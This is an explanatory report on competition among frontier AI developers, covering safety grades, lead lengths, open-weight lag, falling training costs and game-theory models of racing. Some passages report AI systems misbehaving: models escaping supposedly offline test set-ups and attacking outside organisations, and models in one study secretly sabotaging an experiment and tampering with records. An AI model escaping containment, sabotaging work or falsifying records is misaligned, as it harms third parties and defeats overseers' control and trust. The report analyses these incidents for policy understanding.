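CAISI tested the American models with their makers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without anything Z.ai may add to its online service. This comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, but it may understate the safety of the service most of Z.ai's customers use. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

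### How carefully the developers work

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the developers themselves. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 2026. The overall grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, were:

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
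| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The spread suggests that the most and least careful developers are far apart. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example, but credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming. The spread doesn't follow national lines, since the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French.

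The companies look much more alike on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control. None received more than a D+, and six of the nine received an F. If no developer has a credible plan, they might all fail for that reason. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances, according to a finding highlighted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

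The grades measure policies and practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. For example, Google DeepMind came third in the index, but in the results from Lynch and colleagues, its model was the only one to sabotage the experiment secretly more than once. Grok 4.3, from low-scoring xAI, interfered with the experiment in only 3 of 20 runs but tampered with the founder's records in 19 of 20.

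Many models also lack published safety tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Only nine models had results published by the time of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Even so, outsiders have little evidence for estimating how often these projects fail or how correlated their failures are.

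### One contractor, four developers

In the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The same contractor, Irregular, had run the tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regards all four cases as a single issue.

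The tests were supposed to run without an internet connection, but a set-up mistake left one open. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quote Irregular as saying that Meta's case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". By contrast, in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the agents found a way out themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that OpenAI also disclosed a problem during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, so not every containment failure came from one contractor.

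The four cases are closer to one containment failure than to four, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about the models. Models from four developers attacked real systems when they had the opportunity, which suggests a shared tendency. However, at least some of these were hacking exercises, and Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think that whatever they found was part of the exercise. No one can calculate how often models attack in this situation without knowing how many went through the same faulty set-up and did no harm. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected.

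A shared contractor can spread improvements as well as mistakes. Once Irregular corrects its set-up, all its clients benefit, and it has promised to publish advice on running such tests safely. The greater danger is a mistake that makes models look safe. An open connection becomes apparent when a model attacks somebody. But if a widely used test failed to detect a certain kind of deception, every developer that relied on it could release a deceptive model believing it was safe.

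### Laws as a shared minimum

Laws can also make projects more alike, and unlike most other links between projects, they directly affect the least careful ones. In the example of nine projects with a safe method and one holdout, a legal minimum safety standard that cut the holdout's failure rate from 20% to 5% would lower the chance of at least one unsafe system from 33% to 21%.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

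California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027.

These laws set a shared minimum for testing, planning and disclosure. They don't set a maximum failure rate or require a particular safe method, so two developers could both comply and build systems that differ greatly in safety. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some of these frameworks lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last in the institute's index.

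Many projects also fall outside the rules. The EU's law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally doesn't cover research on a model before it reaches the market. A government could therefore build AGI in secret without meeting any of the law's requirements. California's revenue threshold leaves out smaller companies, even if their models are powerful. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and in June 2026 it released what was probably the most capable open-weight model.

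Outside these jurisdictions, the minimum is lower. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees public disclosure of incidents. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern how people use AI and don't require developers to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities.

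Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate, because a law that makes the original developer careful has much less effect on people who alter the model later. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Anthropic could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards with relatively simple techniques. Z.ai, the model's developer, spent two more weeks testing it, but this could not change what people do with their own copies.

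## How many projects matter, and how long a lead lasts

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its safeguards can do harm without running an AGI project. Far more people may therefore be able to use a dangerous system than to build one first. How much this matters depends on what the first builders do before everyone else catches up.

### Many builders or a few

In *AGI in a Vulnerable World* (2020), Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worried that a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one. She thought this especially likely if:

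- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends more on better software than on more computing power.
- Individuals can soon afford much more computing power, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a fairly simple extension of existing methods.
- Developers can't keep their software secret for long, because their security is poor or because somebody is willing to extort information from researchers.

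Her worry was based on the state of machine learning in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams were close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers published openly, and a company that became secretive risked losing recruits.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the world would first pass through a stage in which only a few people could build AGI. One of them probably would, and things would then get much better or much worse so quickly that later projects would come too late to affect the outcome. He allowed for two exceptions. Computing hardware might be so plentiful when somebody found the missing technique that many people could use it at once, or a ban on AGI research might last so long that many people were ready to build AGI when it broke down.

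Another participant doubted that any of the few parties able to build unsafe AGI would do so. If each able party has only a 1% chance of building it, unsafe AGI will typically appear when about a hundred parties have the ability, which is the situation Bergal feared. Assuming the parties decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 10% with ten able parties and 63% with a hundred. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is already 88% with three parties.

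Laws or widespread awareness of the danger, perhaps after a serious accident, might keep the figure as low as 1%. One reply was that an AGI able to cause serious damage would also be clever enough to wait, so the accident might never happen. Another person had met two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to make the universe more complex, and the other was prepared to walk over bodies to build it. Two people are too few to generalize from, but a few like them among the parties able to build AGI would be enough to push the average above 1%.

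Kokotajlo also assumes that the first AGI will have great influence. One participant, who expected gradual progress, imagined one AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, so the weaker systems have twice the resources of the best one and may be more powerful together. The comparison changes if a system is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, because the owner of the best one can then run a huge number of copies.

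Today's AI systems are expensive to develop and also run in huge numbers. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its computing power roughly equally between research and running its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Who is near the front

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The table lists a recent model from each of nine developers, with its score as of mid-2026. The last column gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power each American developer used in December 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

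| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 1.58 million |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 1.00 million |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | No estimate |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | No estimate |
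| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | No estimate |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | No estimate |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 0.62 million |

GPT-5 scored 150 when it took first place in August 2025. Less than a year later, all nine developers had reached or nearly reached that level.

The estimates of computing power are rough. DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, partly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. There are no estimates for the Chinese developers because Epoch AI began with the largest American ones. However, its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also treats the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, since they compete globally with fewer resources.

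The five American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million by May 2026. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from such companies, so a few owners could in principle slow down two of the leading projects.

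Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI, but they may use more than they own. A White House official said Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand (Transformer, *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*).

Spending plans could widen the difference. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

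The 2017 and 2020 surveys counted everyone who was trying to build AGI. For the next few years, the risk depends much more on the number of frontier developers, who could build it soon. If nine frontier projects each have a 5% chance of producing an unsafe system, the chance of at least one unsafe system is 37%. If there are also 63 small projects, making 72 in all, and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of building AGI and would certainly make it unsafe, the total rises only to 37.4%. The small projects matter more in the long run, as the necessary computing power becomes cheaper.

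Another way to count frontier models is to use the training-compute thresholds in the EU's and California's laws. Epoch AI's estimates, some of which it labels speculative, are 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and just under 10^25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If these estimates are right, GPT-5 is below California's threshold of 10^26, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has almost the same score as GPT-5, is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would pass the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would pass 10^26. These forecasts count models rather than developers, and one developer may release several models in a year.

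### How long first place lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes in the top model through June 2026. Since GPT-4, the leading model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, at 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, and a developer can stay ahead by replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. In the same data, OpenAI also seems to have led from December 2025 until at least June 2026 through a series of releases, although Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the leader that June. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is smaller than the margin of error, and says several leads would be moderately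 longer if it counted only clear differences.

A leading developer may hold first place for half a year, but its closest rival is often only weeks behind. A developer that spent two months on extra safety tests could easily lose the lead. No lead since GPT-4's has been long enough for a year of testing.

The leader on another widely used ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, kept changing in the autumn of 2026. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a new version of the index, according to Zvi's *AI #192*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Within days, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and scored three points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

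Public rankings can miss a lead that a developer keeps to itself. Google announced Carbon before outsiders could use it, and a company may use a model internally for months before announcing it. A developer that appears to be behind may also just have finished its tests later.

### How far behind the open models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models shows roughly how long a capability stays exclusive to its first developers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The points may describe the gap better than the months do. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

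Other general estimates are similar. After Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put the lag at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

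The most recent figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, who compares open models with publicly available closed ones on a fixed version of an index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese account of his results up to 3 December 2026, reports that most open models were two to six months behind the closed ones at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind.

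The lag is longer in hacking, the most dangerous skill that anyone has compared in this way. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. One simulated network requires a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

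The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But it warned that the open models had only matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the results don't prove that the gap has widened again, but they give little reason to think it will soon disappear.

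Publishing a model's parameters doesn't let everyone use them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download it can't run it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. A company with a data centre may therefore wait only a few months for a frontier capability, while someone with a good home computer may wait about a year.

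If a safe leader's model reveals a new method of attack, the leader has perhaps half a year to prepare defences before others can run a similar model without safeguards. A developer can eliminate this lag by publishing its best model or letting it be stolen.

### What followers can afford later

Projects that never publish or steal anything can also catch up, because training a system of a given ability takes less computing power every year. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it is 81 times lower after four years. If it falls sixfold each year, it is about 1,300 times lower.

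Published estimates of how fast training requirements fall vary. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models falls 2.8-fold a year (plausible range 1.8 to 5.3), halving roughly every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the annual fall was around fourfold. The table applies such rates to a training run that costs $1 billion today, assuming that chips don't get cheaper.

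| Yearly fall | Total fall after four years | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 8-fold | $120 million |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | $12 million |
| 4-fold | 256-fold | $3.9 million |
| 6-fold | 1,296-fold | $770,000 |

At $1 billion, perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments could pay for the run. At $12 million, thousands of organisations could.

Recent models fit the general pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, with about one-seventh of its estimated training compute. That reduction is faster than any of the yearly rates above, but it is only one comparison, GPT-5's compute figure is speculative, and DeepSeek could learn from what others had already published. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the price of using a model comparable to GPT-4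 has fallen from about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago to about $0.40 now. This 50-fold drop works out at 3.7-fold a year, but unlike training compute, prices also depend on competition and profit margins.

Nobody knows whether the same rates will apply to AGI. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant expected costs to fall quickly if AGI came from a new method, since engineers would not yet have made the obvious improvements. A system that was barely possible with enormous computing power might then become much cheaper in less than a year. If AGI came from a familiar method on the world's largest cluster of chips, the same drop in cost might take a couple of years.

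These rates also give a rough length for the stage that Kokotajlo described, in which only a few can build AGI. A project with a hundredth of the leader's budget has to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold, which takes about four years if the cost falls threefold a year and two and a half if it falls sixfold. The leaders therefore have years to act before many others can build AGI if they keep their methods and models secret, but they may have only months if they don't, which is why Bergal wanted society to consider serious investment in information security.

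Leaders also benefit from more efficient training methods, and will use the savings to train stronger systems. A follower who matches today's best systems in 2030 will probably face much better defences. But a system that can design a deadly virus would still be able to do so, however far ahead the leaders were. Cheap training therefore matters most for dangers like this, where a fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe.

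### Whether a lead can grow

A seven-week lead might matter much more if AI took over AI research. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast, and a rival reaches the same point seven weeks later. In those seven weeks the leader makes 70 weeks' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too and stays seven weeks behind, but the gap between their systems is now as large as a 16-month lead would have produced before.

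The difference could keep growing if each improvement in AI sped up research further. If research speed doubled every two months, a leader would make about fifteen years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. By the end of that year, a rival seven weeks behind would trail by about six and a half years of ordinary progress, and a rival four months behind by more than eleven. *AI 2027* describes this kind of acceleration. By early 2026, its fictional leading company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster than it could without AI assistants, and the speed-up grows from there.

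Shortages of computing power could stop research from accelerating. An automated researcher still has to run experiments, and having ten times as many ideas helps little if there are only enough chips to test a few. Under the simple assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a developer with ten times as many chips works about three times as fast. OpenAI had an estimated 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which would make it only about 20% faster.

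Chips could therefore matter more between countries than between the leading American companies. Before OpenAI launched its automated research "intern", Transformer reported that the company planned to run it with around eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building the intern. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the research priorities.

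So far, a large advantage in chips has produced only a modest lead. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated that the United States had around ten times China's computing power and was about seven months ahead in capabilities. If research speed depended only on chips, the gap should have widened quickly. But followers can skip some of the leader's work by learning from its research, former staff and model outputs. Automating research would tie progress more closely to chips, because computing power could replace scarce researchers, but followers could still copy or steal the leader's work.

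Automated research seems more likely to separate a few well-equipped developers from everyone else than to give one of them a decisive advantage. The leading American companies have similar resources and have repeatedly overtaken one another. A single winner would become more likely if one company automated its research secretly, or if its government gave it most of the country's chips.

If leads were compounding, the top position should change hands less often and open models should fall further behind. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026. On Raschka's measure, the best open model at that time matched a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, a gap within the range of the past two years. But these comparisons cover only publicly available models, so they would not show an acceleration inside a laboratory until the developer released the result.

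## Whether more rivals make each developer less careful

A developer whose closest rival is seven weeks behind has a reason to shorten its safety tests. If developers do this, extra rivals both add projects that could fail and make each project more likely to fail. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N leaves out the second effect because it keeps each project's probability of failure, p, fixed as the number of projects, N, grows.

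Suppose five independent projects each have a 5% chance of producing an unsafe system. The chance of at least one unsafe system is then 23%, and doubling the number of projects raises it to 40%. If the extra competition also makes every project less careful, so that each project's chance rises to 8%, the chance of at least one unsafe system is 57%. But competition might instead make developers more careful, for instance because customers avoid unreliable systems. If each project's chance fell to 2.5%, ten projects would carry about the same risk as the original five.

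Nobody has measured how p changes when new projects enter, so the argument rests mostly on game theory, where models differ on the direction of the effect.

### When only the winner's system matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple, often-cited model in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

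When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because differences in skill mostly decide the race, but a team can overtake almost anyone by skimping if μ is small.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

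Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The level of safety they settle on follows in five steps:

1. If every team chooses the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
2. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
3. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from cutting the corner is therefore εse/μ.
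4. If the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.
5. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

The number of teams affects the result at the fourth step. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning suffers from its own carelessness only one time in five, but it gains as much from cutting a corner as it would in a race between two teams. The risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount.

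Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with e = 0.5, and its percentages don't estimate the risk of any real race.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 10 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 | 10 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
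| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% | 12% | 27% | 44% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but when each team knows only its own capability and the maximum capability μ is 4, five teams are slightly safer than two. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, it takes full precautions once x reaches 1.5 in a race of two or 3 in a race of five. The winner falls below that threshold 14% of the time with two teams and 24% of the time with five. When that happens, the winner of five is usually proportionally closer to the threshold, so its average risk is one in six, compared with one in three for the winner of two. The overall risk is therefore about 4% with five teams and 5% with two. With ten teams the threshold is 5.5, which no team can reach, so every team skimps on safety and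 the risk is 34%.

In this model, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge has no particular reason to cut them.

The model includes only the winner's AI. In it, the team that finishes third never builds an unsafe system a year later, so the results leave out the risk that comes simply from having more systems. The model therefore describes a world in which the first AGI determines the outcome, perhaps through a decisive strategic advantage.

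### When anyone's carelessness can harm everyone

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption that only the winner's system matters and gets the opposite result about the effect of more rivals. In his model, each player develops its own version of the same technology and decides how much freedom to give it. More freedom makes a version stronger in the contest that follows, but if any version passes some unknown level of freedom, it becomes catastrophic and everyone suffers.

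All the players end up equally careless, because any player that is more careful than the least careful one can relax to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. How careful they can all be depends on the player that most wants to win. This is a weakest-link problem, but a worse one than Hirshleifer's island, where nobody gained an advantage over his neighbours by building a low dyke.

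However, having more players makes each one less reckless. A small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins, but the player who loosens them still suffers the full catastrophe if it goes wrong. The temptation to loosen is proportional to v(N − 1)/(N(N + v)), where N is the number of players and v is the value of winning relative to the harm from a catastrophe. If v is 0.1, the temptation is 63% lower with ten players than with two.

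This depends on players fearing catastrophe more than they want to win. If winning is worth ten times the loss, the temptation under the same formula is 28% higher with five players than with two. Polborn illustrates the range with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Compton at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which corresponds to v = 0. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million.

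The two models reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about a losing team's carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it harms nobody, so a team with many rivals can mostly ignore the danger it creates. Polborn assumes that it can kill everyone, including the team itself. If the first AGI decides the outcome, extra rivals are likely to make each developer less careful, but later systems add little risk. If every project's system remains dangerous, the number of projects matters more, but developers have more reason to be careful. Counting both the reduced care and the risk from each extra system in full could therefore overstate the total risk.

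### A model with numbers attached

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect. The model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but also lets rivals finish first and improves their chances of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

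In this model, a developer competing with one other accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. The required reduction rises to 8.3 points with three developers and 10.6 with four. If all developers instead followed a single pace set to maximise their joint value, a reduction of only 0.25 points would justify the delay.

The requirement rises with numbers for two reasons. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as others join. Each also has more rivals from which it could take the prize. The results are:

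| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

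The 75% is an input that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He also assumed that three racing developers would use half their computing power for capability research, and adjusted how much a head start matters until they did. The figures for other numbers of developers follow from those choices. The 81% reflects a ceiling, because the model reserves 5% of computing power for safety and four developers would already use all the rest for research.

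Small changes to the contest matter as much as removing a competitor. If a head start counted for half as much, three developers would face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two developers face in the main version. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce that risk to 3.8%. The direction of the result stays the same under these changes, but the 53% and 81% figures depend too much on the assumptions to serve as forecasts.

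The main version also spreads a fixed amount of danger across the developers, so at any given pace, three create no more danger in total than two. The rise from 53% to 75% therefore comes entirely from faster development. Gan also considered the case where each developer adds its own fixed hazard. The required reduction then peaks at three developers. By his formula, it is 7.5 points with two, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 again with five, so five developers would each choose the same pace as two would. Total risk still rises from one developer to five in the cases he calculated, because there are more sources of danger. This agrees with Polborn that developers don't simply become more reckless as their number grows, once each bears the same part of its own hazard.

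### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. With more firms, a larger fraction of the pool goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic.

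As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between two firms, and each firm assigns 20 to speed and 30 to safety. In total, 40 people work on speed, and each system has 30 people making it safe. If the same 100 researchers are split evenly among five firms, and each firm assigns 12 to speed, 60 people work on speed and each system has eight people making it safe. Even if the five firms kept the original proportions, each system would have 12 people making it safe.

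Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

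The number of firms affects what governments should do about computing power. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra into safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A general restriction on chips could do harm if only a few firms were competing and it left them too little to spare for safety.

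The effect of splitting a fixed pool of resources is probably strongest in the short run. Chip factories can't expand quickly, so a project started this year takes some chips that another would have used. Over several years, new projects also attract new money and cause companies to build more factories, so the pool grows.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would not slow down no matter how bad the possible disaster was, because it would also hit those who waited.

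Suppose two countries can each deploy AGI at a cost of 1. The AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the country that deployed it gains V and the other gains nothing. Otherwise, both lose 20. A country that goes first expects 0.8V − 4 − 1, and a country that lets its rival go first expects −4. The 4 cancels out, so going first is better whenever V exceeds 1.25. But deploying is better than having no AGI only if V exceeds 6.25. Between those values, each country deploys to forestall the other, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

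If each country loses 100 in a disaster, they still start racing at V = 1.25, but deployment isn't worthwhile until V exceeds 26.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without deterring any country from racing.

The effect is stronger if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first then also reduces the expected loss from disaster by 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because a sincere wish to prevent a catastrophe makes each side act sooner.

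The weak point of the comparison is that the loss cancels out only if the rival will deploy when the first country waits. If the rival would wait too, holding back avoids the disaster, and the size of the loss matters a great deal. Tan assumes the rival will deploy because he takes the race as already under way. He contrasts this with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players who haven't yet started can both choose restraint if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

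The number of rivals could matter here, although Tan models only two players and says informally that the cancellation holds for more. The more rivals a developer has, the less reason it has to believe that its own restraint will prevent an early launch. Suppose a developer thinks each rival is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others. Holding back then has a 90% chance of preventing an early launch if there is one rival, but only a 43% chance if there are eight.

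*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about risk. In its model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and more likely the further ahead it gets. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but they can't keep racing when it is high, because each would gain by holding back even if its rival never slowed down. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

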